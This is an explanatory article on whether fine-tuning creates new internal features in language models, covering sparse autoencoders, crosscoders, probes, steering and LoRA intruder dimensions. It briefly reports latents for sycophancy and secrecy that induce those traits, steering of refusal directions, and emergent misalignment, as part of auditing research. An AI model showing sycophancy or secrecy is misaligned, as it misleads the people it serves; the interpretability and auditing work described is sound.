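# What would count as a genuinely new feature created by fine-tuning

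## What is a feature, and what does fine-tuning do to a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, its numerical parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text well. In fine-tuning, they adjust the same weights further, using far less data, chosen so that the network answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems. Fine-tuning changes what a model does, but researchers disagree about whether it creates internal features that the model lacked or strengthens and reconnects features that pretraining had already formed. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Within that field, it falls under model diffing, the study of internal differences between two models, such as a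 pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token the transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what has gathered at the token's own position. Each part adds its output to the vector and overwrites nothing, so that after layer ℓ

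h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The vector is therefore a running sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers have added so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and they call the numbers in it for a given input the model's activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind that recurs in this literature, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, according to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Whatever one of its layers passes to the next about a token therefore has to fit into 2,304 numbers.

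### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, for instance that the text is in French, or that a bracket is still open. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, takes each feature to be a direction in the space of activations. The residual stream is then roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α the strength of that feature in the present input. Adding more of a direction should push the model towards behaving as if the property were there. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. It has a good deal of evidence behind it, but other researchers have found representations that spread over several dimensions or lie along curved surfaces, and a feature of that kind would be hard to find with most of the methods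 in this debate.

Looking for features in single neurons, meaning single coordinates of a layer's activations, mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. One is rotation. Nothing in the residual stream ties features to the coordinate axes, and if two orthogonal feature directions sit at 45 degrees to the axes, both coordinates will respond to both features.

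The other cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually orthogonal directions. If a model has more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature also picks up traces of the features it overlaps with. This causes little error as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active on the same input. Shi and colleagues' smallest example stores two features in a single number, one as positive values and the other as negative values. A readout that cuts off at zero recovers both exactly, except when they occur together and cancel. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, they occur together on one input in ten thousand.

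Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature. But in either case, polysemantic neurons rule out comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version neuron by neuron. Ordinary fine-tuning adds no neurons or dimensions, so any new feature has to share the space with everything already in it.

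### Sparse autoencoders, and why a latent is an estimate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a language model in order to find feature directions without naming them in advance. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave one of the early demonstrations. Their SAE takes in one activation vector x. It computes a longer list of coefficients, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It returns a reconstruction x̂, which is a sum of dictionary vectors, each weighted by its coefficient. Training minimises

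loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, weighted by the constant α. Because every active coefficient increases the loss, training drives most of them to zero on any given input. The smaller of the two models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied has a residual stream of 512 dimensions. With a dictionary twice that size, the SAE has 1,024 entries for reconstructing each activation, and it uses only a few at a time.

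Each entry of the dictionary, called a latent, has an activation strength that varies with the input and a fixed decoder vector. Multiplying the two gives the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues examined one latent that was active mostly on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the residual stream, the predicted score of the token "s" fell more than that of any other token, as we would expect if the latent helps to predict possessives and contractions like "let's".

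This latent did not respond to every apostrophe, though. Others responded to apostrophes in other contexts, such as "don't" or "we'll". We cannot tell from the dictionary whether the model has one apostrophe feature or several. Cunningham and colleagues use one symbol for the network's unknown features and another for the dictionary vectors that are supposed to approximate them.

A latent is only an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be far off. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values often share fewer than half their latents. A larger dictionary may split one latent into several narrower ones. A general latent may also fail to activate where it should. For example, a latent for "starts with S" can stay inactive on the word "short" because a more specific latent has absorbed part of its direction. Good scores on standard tests are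 limited evidence that an SAE's latents match the model's features, since Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs with directions barely moved from their random initial values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests. So a researcher who finds a latent only in the fine-tuned model cannot yet conclude that the feature exists only there.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

A base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained further. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to reproduce example responses to given prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from an automatic check or from a reward model, a second network typically trained on human preferences. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher, usually a larger model, either by copying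 the teacher's probabilities for the next token or by training on text the teacher generated. Chat-tuning is the whole process of turning a base model into an assistant that answers in dialogue, and usually combines several of these methods.

Gemma 2 2B shows how thoroughly training methods can be mixed. Its developers used distillation to pretrain it on 2 trillion tokens. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, mostly on responses from a larger teacher model, followed by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and averaged the weights of several resulting models. They also trained the chat version on a fixed dialogue format, in which control tokens mark where the user's and model's turns begin and end. Comparing the base model with the chat model therefore measures the combined effect of all the steps after pretraining, and attributing a difference to any one of them would require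 further experiments.

### Four tools for testing a feature

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property from weighted sums of a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the activations contain the property in an easily readable form. A probe on the *base* model can therefore show that a supposedly new feature was present before fine-tuning, but it does not show that the model uses the feature. A probe can also fail when the feature is present. In the example of two features in one number, no linear readout can account for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the two become, while the readout with a cut-off at zero recovers them almost perfectly.

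Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a chosen direction v to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and observes how the output changes. To study refusal, researchers commonly compute v by taking the average activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average over prompts that it answers. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, adding or removing this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. They caution that a steering vector may disturb several features at once, so success is evidence of causal influence but does not explain the mechanism.

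Activation patching replaces part of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from another. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a variant with Vanessa in Bob's place, saved the latents' activations, and patched some of them into the run on the original sentence. They needed to patch relatively few latents to move the prediction towards the variant's, and fewer than when they used principal components, an older way of choosing directions. In model diffing, the two runs can come from two different models.

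All of this needs a measure of how far apart two predictions are. A language model's prediction is a probability for every possible next token, and the standard measure for comparing two such distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the predictions agree exactly and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P favours. Suppose only two continuations are possible, and the chat model gives them 90% and 10% while the base model gives them 50% each. The divergence of the chat model from the base model is then about 0.37 in natural-log units. In the other direction it is about 0.51, so KL divergence is a distance only in a loose sense. Researchers can insert a latent's contribution into the base model and measure how much of the divergence from the chat model disappears. A latent that closes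 much of the gap matters to the change in behaviour, whether or not the feature behind it is new.

### The dispute

Many researchers have concluded, from both the behaviour and the internals of models, that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what pretraining built. About a thousand examples can be enough to turn a base model into a passable assistant, and the tuned model's predictions shift mainly on tokens of style. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) groups these findings under the name "Surface Alignment Hypothesis". Jain and colleagues, whose work *TuCo* (2025) summarises, fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks and found that the training had formed "wrappers" over pretrained capabilities. These wrappers were usually in a small part of the network, and a little more fine-tuning could remove them. The related studies that *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) reviews found that fine-tuning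 mainly changes the pathways by which an input activates an ability and leaves the ability itself in place. SAEs trained on a base model also usually still work well on the post-trained one, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah interpret in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) as a sign that post-training keeps the model's stock of concepts.

None of this excludes new features. A dictionary can transfer well overall and still miss a few hundred directions that contribute little to the total reconstruction. A small fine-tuning dataset does not rule out new features either. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in an idealised setting, fine-tuning can add a neuron for a feature unseen in pretraining while leaving the old features intact, using a number of samples that grows only in proportion to the dimension of the problem. A two-layer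 network on Gaussian data is far from a language model, but the theorem shows that fine-tuning can create a feature in principle, so the dispute is about what happens in practice.

Some results from dictionary methods suggest instead that fine-tuning creates new features. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers two models at once, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. By the standard criterion, 3,176 of its latents belonged to the chat model alone, but they showed that many of these were artifacts of the training penalty. They also found that "conclusive evidence" for the opposite view was still missing. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned and base models share most crosscoder latents, but also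 concluded that supervised fine-tuning "rapidly introduces many highly specialized features".

The answer matters because developers and auditors want to know what a model could be made to do before someone makes it do it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls the question of whether fine-tuning surfaces latent capabilities or imparts new ones "essential for capability evaluation and safety". If fine-tuning only adjusts existing features, auditors can study the base model to learn what later training can bring out, and can check which features on a known list have grown stronger. Marks and colleagues cite a case that makes this approach attractive. Latents for sycophancy and secrecy are strongly active on pretraining text in which people show those traits, and injecting these latents produces the same traits in the assistant. If fine-tuning also creates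 features, the list will be incomplete. A dictionary trained on the base model would have no latent for a new feature, which would appear, if at all, in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct or scattered across latents that stand for something else.

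## What could it mean for a feature to be new?

Researchers who agree on every measurement of a base model and its fine-tuned version can still disagree about whether fine-tuning created a feature, because they may have different criteria for when a feature of one model is the same as a feature of the other. They may also mean different things by "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called features, including single neurons, directions in activation space, and the nodes of a circuit, which is a subnetwork that causes a particular behaviour. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of the SAE itself. By that definition, training a second SAE from different random starting values would produce new features even if the model's weights had not changed.

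### Same direction or same inputs?

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted a single dictionary to the activations of all 12 layers of BERT, an early transformer. Because the layers share a dictionary, a feature in layer 2 is the same as a feature in layer 4 if it has the same direction. At the input, one direction is strongly active on the word "left" in several senses, but by layer 4 its strongest activations all come from the verb, as in "he left". Yun and colleagues still count this as one feature, even though the inputs that trigger it have changed.

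Crosscoders instead treat a feature as the same in two models if it is active on the same inputs, whatever direction each model uses for it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave each latent one activation strength and a separate decoder vector for every layer or model. When they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the two decoder vectors of a shared latent almost always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents out of a million the alignment was very low or negative. These features count as new if we go by direction, but not if we go by inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases, but they did not investigate further.

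### What fine-tuning can do to a feature

On an input x, a feature adds its strength α(x) times its direction φ to the residual stream, and later layers respond to whatever lies along φ. Fine-tuning can change any part of this:

- strengthen the feature, by scaling α up
- weaken it, by scaling α down
- turn its direction, by replacing φ with another vector
- change its triggers, so that α responds to different inputs
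- change its effects, by altering how later layers read φ
- combine features, for instance by writing two of them along one direction
- create a feature, by adding a term α(x)·φ that the base model lacked

The line between combining existing features and creating new ones is not sharp. A network computes all its later features from earlier ones, so if a feature built from existing ones could not count as new, nothing fine-tuning did would count as creation.

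### One example in four versions

Let x₁ be 1 if a text is a request and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the text concerns something dangerous. Treat them as independent, with each equal to 1 half the time. Suppose the base model's hidden state is

h = x₁e₁ + x₂e₂ + 0.05·(x₁ AND x₂)·v

where e₁, e₂ and v are orthogonal directions of length one. The term x₁ AND x₂ is 1 only for dangerous requests. A single neuron can compute it, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the output layer converts anything along v into a push towards refusal. Now compare four fine-tuned versions:

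- *Amplified*: the coefficient 0.05 becomes 1.
- *Retriggered*: the model writes 0.05·v whenever x₁ is 1, whatever x₂ is.
- *Newly read*: the hidden state stays as it was. In this case the base model's output layer ignored v, and fine-tuning makes it respond.
- *Created*: the base model's coefficient is 0, and the fine-tuned model writes AND along v with coefficient 1.

Each version should refuse more often than its base model. Whether it has a new feature depends on which of five criteria we apply.

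### Is it written, and is it readable?

By the most literal criterion, a feature is new if the base model writes nothing along its direction, v. To test this, a researcher projects the base model's activations onto v and checks whether the result varies with AND. Only the created version passes, because the other three start from a base model that already writes 0.05 along v.

In a real model, the projection is never exactly zero. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically overlap by about 1/48, so six unrelated features of strength one can produce a stray signal of about 0.05. Such noise is hard to tell from a weak feature, and researchers usually work with a ratio and a cut-off. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) used least squares to estimate how strongly a latent's contribution is present in the base activations,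 and divided this by the same estimate for the chat model. They counted latents with a ratio of at most 0.3 as chat-only. The created version scores 0, but the amplified version scores 0.05 and would also qualify. With that cut-off, a "chat-only" feature is at least 3.3 times as strong in the chat model, but the base model may still have it.

The criterion can also count an old feature as new. This would happen if the base model had written AND along some other direction u and fine-tuning had only moved it to v, because the base model would then contain nothing along v.

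We can avoid this by asking about information instead of directions. A feature is then new if no simple probe, usually a linear one, can read it from the base activations. But although the base model with coefficient 0 never computes AND, its hidden state still contains x₁ and x₂. A linear classifier with the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 would therefore identify the dangerous requests with 100% accuracy.

Predicting AND as a number is harder. The best linear prediction from the two bits is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4, which gives −1/4 when both are 0, 1/4 when one of them is 1, and 3/4 when both are 1. It is wrong by exactly 1/4 every time, so its mean squared error is 1/16. AND equals 1 on a quarter of inputs, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and the regression explains

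1 − (1/16)/(3/16) = 2/3

of that variance. A base model without any AND feature thus allows a perfect classifier and a fairly good regression. A successful probe does not prove that the feature existed before fine-tuning.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model can represent a feature. A feature is weakly represented if some hyperplane separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it. It is ε-linearly represented if a linear readout gives its value to within ε on every input. The base model with coefficient 0 represents AND weakly, but ε-linearly only for ε above 1/4. With coefficient 0.05 and no noise, multiplying the projection onto v by 20 gives AND exactly. Hänni and colleagues prefer the stricter notion, ε-linear representation, because later layers can compute with such features. They prove that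 two features can be weakly represented even when no further MLP layer can make their AND separable.

Even when a feature meets the stricter notion, that does not show that training built it. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights represents every pairwise AND of its inputs to within ε, as long as few inputs are active at once. The required width grows roughly as 1/ε². An AND probe can therefore succeed on random activations, as Shi and colleagues note.

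A more careful probe would target the third of the variance that x₁ and x₂ leave unexplained. Since AND = (x₁ + x₂ − XOR)/2, where XOR is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, that remainder is XOR up to a scale factor and a constant. A linear regression on the two bits explains none of XOR's variance. If a linear probe can read XOR from the base activations, those activations contain something beyond the two bits, although a random layer could have produced it.

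### Inputs, effects and the length of a description

The crosscoder's notion of identity suggests that a feature is new if no base feature fires on the same inputs. To test this, researchers run both models on the same texts and compare activations. In the created version, the closest base features to AND are x₁ and x₂. Each has a correlation of 0.58 with AND, so whether AND counts as new depends on the correlation required for a match. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, matched latents across two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They found about 11,000 matches when they required a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 when they required 0.5. AND would count as new at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

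The choice of texts matters as much. If every text in the collection is dangerous, x₁ and AND fire on exactly the same inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis to test on new positive examples and on hard negatives, which here would be harmless requests and dangerous texts that contain no request.

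The retriggered version is old on this criterion, because after fine-tuning v fires on the same inputs as the base feature x₁. If v had moved to inputs that no base feature fires on, the answer would depend on the tool used to find features. Dumas and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on the chat model has trouble detecting latents that the chat model reuses in a new context, whereas a crosscoder learns chat-specific latents for them.

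Another criterion, based on steering, is that a direction is new if adding it to the base model's activations has no effect. Only the newly read version meets this criterion. The created version fails because its base model would already have refused if any layer had written v, even though none did. In a large model, few directions would count as new by this criterion. With more features than dimensions, v will overlap with directions that later layers read, and a big enough push along almost any vector will change the output. An effect from v is therefore evidence against newness only if it is clearly distinguishable from the effect of random vectors of the same length.

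Under the last criterion, economy, a feature is new if a short description of the fine-tuned model needs a dictionary element that a short description of the base model did not. We can test this by fitting the smallest dictionary that reconstructs each model's activations to a chosen accuracy. In the created version, the dictionary grows from two elements to three after fine-tuning. In the retriggered version, the dictionary shrinks from three to two, because e₁ and 0.05·v now always occur together and merge into e₁ + 0.05·v. We can say that fine-tuning rewired v, or that it turned the "request" direction slightly and deleted AND. The activations fit both descriptions equally well.

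For the amplified version, the answer depends on how accurate the description must be. In the base model, the v term accounts for about 0.09% of the activation variance, so a description that tolerates even a small error would leave it out. After fine-tuning, the term accounts for 27%, so the description needs an extra element even though the feature was already in the base model.

The opposite error, in which a created feature looks old, is also possible. Shi and colleagues observe that one latent for a conjunction can incur a smaller sparsity penalty than separate latents for its parts. An SAE trained on the base model with coefficient 0 could therefore assign e₁ + e₂ a latent that fires exactly when both bits are 1. Its dictionary would then already contain an AND latent, although the model never computes AND.

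| A feature is new if... | Amplified | Retriggered | Newly read | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the base writes nothing along its direction | old | old | old | new |
| no simple probe reads it from the base | old | old | old | old for a classifier, new if the readout must be accurate |
| no base feature fires on the same inputs | old | old | old | new, unless the match can be loose |
| its direction has no effect in the base | old | old | new | old |
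| a short description needs an extra element | old if exact, new if small terms drop out | old | old | new |

No version is new by all five criteria. The created version would be if its base model had also ignored v, given an accurate readout and a strict match. The retriggered version is old by every criterion, although fine-tuning now pushes it towards refusing every request, including harmless ones. An audit only for new features would miss that change.

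### Definitions that researchers can test

Several recent works try to give definitions of a feature that experiments can check, and "new" means something different under each. Barez and colleagues define a feature of a concept as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. By this definition, the newly read version gains a feature, because v predicted dangerous requests in the base model but had no effect until fine-tuning. Yet the activations at that layer are identical before and after fine-tuning, so no SAE or crosscoder trained on them could find the difference.

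*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* separates prediction from causation, using sentiment as an example. A feature may predict sentiment, allow steering of it, or represent the model's own judgement of it, and each claim needs its own test. Shi and colleagues also separate the two, distinguishing six levels of claim. The weakest is that some decoder does better than a guess made without the activations, and the strongest is that an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A feature can be present in the base model at one level and absent at another, so calling it new tells the reader little unless the level is specified.

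The most ambitious attempt is the theory of atomic features that Peng and colleagues published in October 2026. They assume that there is a fixed list of directions, called atoms, and that every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms with non-negative strengths. They then prove that the list is unique in the following sense if the inputs combine the atoms in sufficiently varied ways: any smaller dictionary that still reconstructs every activation must sometimes use at least twice as many elements at once. If real models satisfied these conditions, there would be a fact about which features a model has, and a new feature would be an atom with no counterpart in the base model.

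The AND example does not satisfy them. Two bits produce only four different hidden states, and AND never fires unless x₁ does. For features nested like this, Peng and colleagues give an identity that shows what goes wrong. Applied to the example with coefficient 1, it says that for any λ ≥ 0

x₁e₁ + AND·v = (x₁ + λ·AND)·e₁ + AND·(v − λe₁)

Both sides describe the same activations, and the elements on each side fire on the same inputs. We cannot determine from the activations whether the direction of AND is v or v − λe₁, but in either case we know when it fires. This is a reason to prefer the crosscoder's way of identifying nested features over that of Yun and colleagues. Peng and colleagues define recovery of a direction and recovery of a firing pattern separately, and for nested features they prove only recovery of the firing pattern.

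Their other main result is that a dictionary too small to hold every atom, as real ones probably are, recovers the atoms most frequent in its training text. The guarantee covers any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of the atoms too rare to fit. An atom can therefore enter the dictionary by becoming more common in the training text. If dangerous requests are rare in web text and common in chat logs, a dictionary trained on chat logs may contain a latent for them that a dictionary trained on web text lacks, even if both are trained on the same model.

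Peng and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same embedding model but on different collections of text, and looked for pairs of directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Depending on the collections, between 26% and 59% of the directions had a match, compared with at most 15% of principal components. This supports the idea of shared atoms, but at least 41% of the directions had no match even though the model was the same. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. If the figures are similar there, comparing an SAE trained on web text for the base model with one trained on dialogues for the chat model would produce many apparently new features, even if fine-tuning had added none.

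## How can a new direction be told from a weak one that was already there?

A model's residual stream contains every possible direction before fine-tuning, so only the model's use of a direction can be new. To show that fine-tuning created a feature, a researcher has to show that the base model did not represent the property along that direction, even weakly. Overlap with other features makes this hard to establish.

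### How much room is there?

If u and v are random directions of length one in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that u lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this gives the earlier figure of 1/48, or roughly 0.02.

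Much larger cosines are very rare. A standard bound on the area of a spherical cap gives

P(|cosine| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2)

N random directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with a cosine above ε is less than N²·exp(−dε²/2). If N is at most exp(dε²/4), this expected number is below 1, so some draw must contain no such pair. For d = 2,304 and ε = 0.2, the exponent is 23.04, and exp(23.04) is about ten billion. The space therefore has room for ten billion directions with pairwise cosines below 0.2, although only 2,304 directions can be exactly orthogonal to one another.

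The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, which can be far below the true number. At ε = 0.1, it gives 317 directions, fewer than the number of orthogonal directions. A space can also have room for more directions than usable features. Shi and colleagues point out that directions can be well separated in pairs and still be impossible to read when many are active together.

Even so, there is room for new features. Suppose the base model already uses a million directions and fine-tuning adds a new feature along a random one. The chance that the new direction has a cosine above 0.2 with any of the old ones is less than one in ten trillion. Low cosines with every known feature are therefore poor evidence that a direction is new, because a weak base feature that nobody has catalogued could have equally low cosines, and so would a random vector that represents nothing.

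We also can't look for directions along which the base model shows no activity, because if its features span the space, its activations vary along every direction. An "unused" direction can only be one where this variation carries no information about the property in question, apart from what other features contribute through overlap.

### Finding a weak feature

Suppose a researcher has found a direction v in the fine-tuned model and wants to know whether the base model already wrote the same property along it. She runs the base model on texts with labels for the property and projects the activations onto v. Shi and colleagues split such a readout into three parts:

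projection = signal + cross-talk + residual

The signal is the feature's own strength. Cross-talk is what other active features add because their directions overlap with v, and the residual is everything the list of features leaves out. Let σ be the standard deviation of the projection on tokens without the property, and suppose the property adds 0.05σ.

On a single token this is almost invisible. If the background is normally distributed and half of the tokens have the property, the best cut-off on the projection classifies 51% of them correctly. Averaging helps, because the mean over N independent tokens has a standard error of only σ/√N. The signal then stands

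0.05σ / (σ/√N) = 0.05·√N

standard errors above the background, which reaches five at N = 10,000. This assumes that she knows the background mean precisely. If she estimates it from an equally large set of tokens without the property, each set needs 20,000.

In practice she would need more tokens, because tokens from the same text are not independent. If each text contributes 100 tokens whose projections correlate at 0.1, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so she would need 109,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Five standard errors is a strict threshold, but researchers rarely test only one direction, and a strict threshold limits false alarms across many tests. A scan of 16,384 latents would produce about 745 false alarms at two standard errors and about 0.01 at five.

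The same arithmetic applies to negative results. With 400 independent tokens, a feature weaker than 0.25σ would usually fall short of five standard errors. A team that finds nothing in such a sample has therefore put an upper limit on the feature's strength in the base model, but the feature could still have been present below that limit.

### Overlap can look like a weak feature

More data does not help against cross-talk. Suppose v stands for requests for something dangerous, and the base model has an ordinary, strong feature for mentions of weapons, with strength 3σ and a cosine of 0.02 with v. If weapons come up in every dangerous request in the test set and in none of the other texts, the weapons feature adds

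3σ × 0.02 = 0.06σ

to the projection. That is slightly more than the real weak feature would add, and it reaches five standard errors sooner, after about 7,000 tokens. A cosine of 0.02 is also what we expect between two random directions, so leaks of this size are the normal case. Ten such features, with overlaps of random sign, would typically add or subtract 0.19σ. Overlap can hide a feature as well as imitate one: a real signal of 0.05σ and a leak of −0.06σ nearly cancel.

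One control is to repeat the measurement with random directions, ideally ones along which the activations vary as much as they do along v. Here they would typically show differences of about 0.06σ, so neither the leak nor a real feature of 0.05σ would stand out. The researcher could then no longer claim that the base model had the feature, but would not have shown that the model lacked it. A projection far above the random range rules out an accidental overlap of ordinary size, but it could still be a leak from a related feature, because related features may lie closer together than random vectors do. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features form clusters.

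Shuffling the labels, ideally by whole texts, guards against sampling noise and against probes that have memorised their training examples. It doesn't help with overlap, because the leak from the weapons feature depends on the true labels just as a real signal does, and shuffling removes both.

To deal with the leak, she can balance the texts so that weapons come up equally often with and without a dangerous request, or she can subtract the weapons direction from the activations. If the signal remains, weapons do not explain it, though some other feature might. In a model with more features than dimensions, she cannot rule out every other feature by subtracting its direction, because subtracting enough directions also removes v. Subtracting one direction with a cosine of 0.02 with v removes only 0.04% of v's squared length, but subtracting 1,000 random directions removes about 43%, and subtracting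 2,304 independent ones leaves nothing.

Controls of this kind can overturn a result, as in a study of chess-playing transformers that Shi and colleagues review. SAE latents from an early layer scored 0.52 for reconstructing the board, although probes found little information about the board there. When the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. A randomly initialised network is also a useful comparison. Probes on one scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number because players tend to lose them as the game goes on.

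The researcher can also run a causal test by deleting the base model's projection onto v and checking whether its answers to dangerous requests change more than when she deletes projections onto random vectors. If they do, the model uses something along v, but that could still be the leaked weapons signal. If they do not, an effect of 0.05σ may have been too small to detect. Steering with a larger push along v shows whether later layers respond to it, but they may respond even if the base model never writes it, as in the AND example.

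These tests can set an upper limit on the feature's strength in the base model. Suppose v has a strength of 2σ in the fine-tuned model, the base projection is 0.06σ, and leaks of up to 0.12σ in either direction are plausible. The feature's strength in the base model was then at most 0.18σ, or 9% of its present strength, and perhaps zero. The researcher can report that fine-tuning strengthened the feature at least elevenfold, but not that it started from zero.

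### When all activations grow

A feature can appear amplified when fine-tuning has only lengthened the model's activation vectors, without favouring any feature. If every activation h becomes 1.1·h, every projection grows by 10%, so a researcher who examines one feature will find that it has become stronger, even though its share of the activation has not changed. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so uniform growth would make almost no difference to what the next layer computes.

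Growth can make a latent seem new. Suppose a latent becomes active when its input exceeds 1. An input of 0.95 in the base model leaves it inactive, but 10% growth raises the input to 1.045 and activates it. Growth also makes rankings by raw increase unreliable, because latents that were already very active gain the most from it. A latent with a mean activation of 2 gains 0.2 from 10% growth, so it ranks above one that doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

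Researchers can correct for this by rescaling both models' activations to the same average length, or by comparing against a second model fine-tuned for as long on harmless data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) designs its comparison to cancel out shifts due merely to domain-specific fine-tuning. It then takes the 200 latents that increase most in each domain and the 200 that decrease most. This kind of subtraction removes growth that all the fine-tuned models share, but not growth that only the harmful data produce.

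### Intruder dimensions

Researchers have also looked for new directions in the weights instead of the activations. They study low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it. The tuned matrix is W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices. Their product can change W along at most r directions, where r is the rank of the update.

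Singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The matrix turns input along vᵢ into output along uᵢ, scaled by σᵢ. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared these singular vectors before and after training. They call a singular vector of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix W is below a chosen threshold. Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, they found many intruders after LoRA and almost none after full fine-tuning, in which all weights can change. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared with LoRA updates of rank 256 and lower, but a version tuned on mathematics with rank 2,048 had none.

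Intruders could be new features. Shuttleworth and colleagues conjecture that they are specific to the fine-tuning task, but their experiments give this mixed support. In LLaMA2-7B tuned on mathematics with rank 256, they cut the top intruder in every matrix to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's prediction of pretraining text disappeared. In RoBERTa-base, a smaller model tuned with rank 1 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting the top intruders to 10% of their strength lowered accuracy by 18.7%. So intruders can carry part of what the model has learned, at least when the update to each matrix is limited to one direction.

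This still does not make an intruder a new feature. A singular vector is a direction a matrix can write strongly. To count as a feature, it would also have to track some property of the input, and we cannot determine this from the weights alone.

The low cosines are weak evidence too. Shuttleworth and colleagues note that a vector's squared cosines with a full set of n orthogonal singular vectors add up to 1, so all the cosines can be as small as 1/√n. In 2,304 dimensions, a vector can lie entirely within the span of the old singular vectors and have a cosine of 0.021 with each. Many base features may have similarly low cosines, because features in superposition overlap and are more numerous than the singular vectors, which are orthogonal and number at most 2,304 for a matrix of that size. If fine-tuning amplifies such a feature enough, its direction becomes an intruder even though the feature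 is old.

Meaningless updates also produce intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues expect one whenever someone adds λvvᵀ to W, where v is a random vector and λ is larger than W's largest singular value. Xie and Alanwar (2026) build on this in *The Intruder Threshold* by computing a critical strength for each layer from the singular values of W alone. They predict an intruder once the strongest component of the update exceeds that strength. The predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured value in 82% of 9,840 layer scans.

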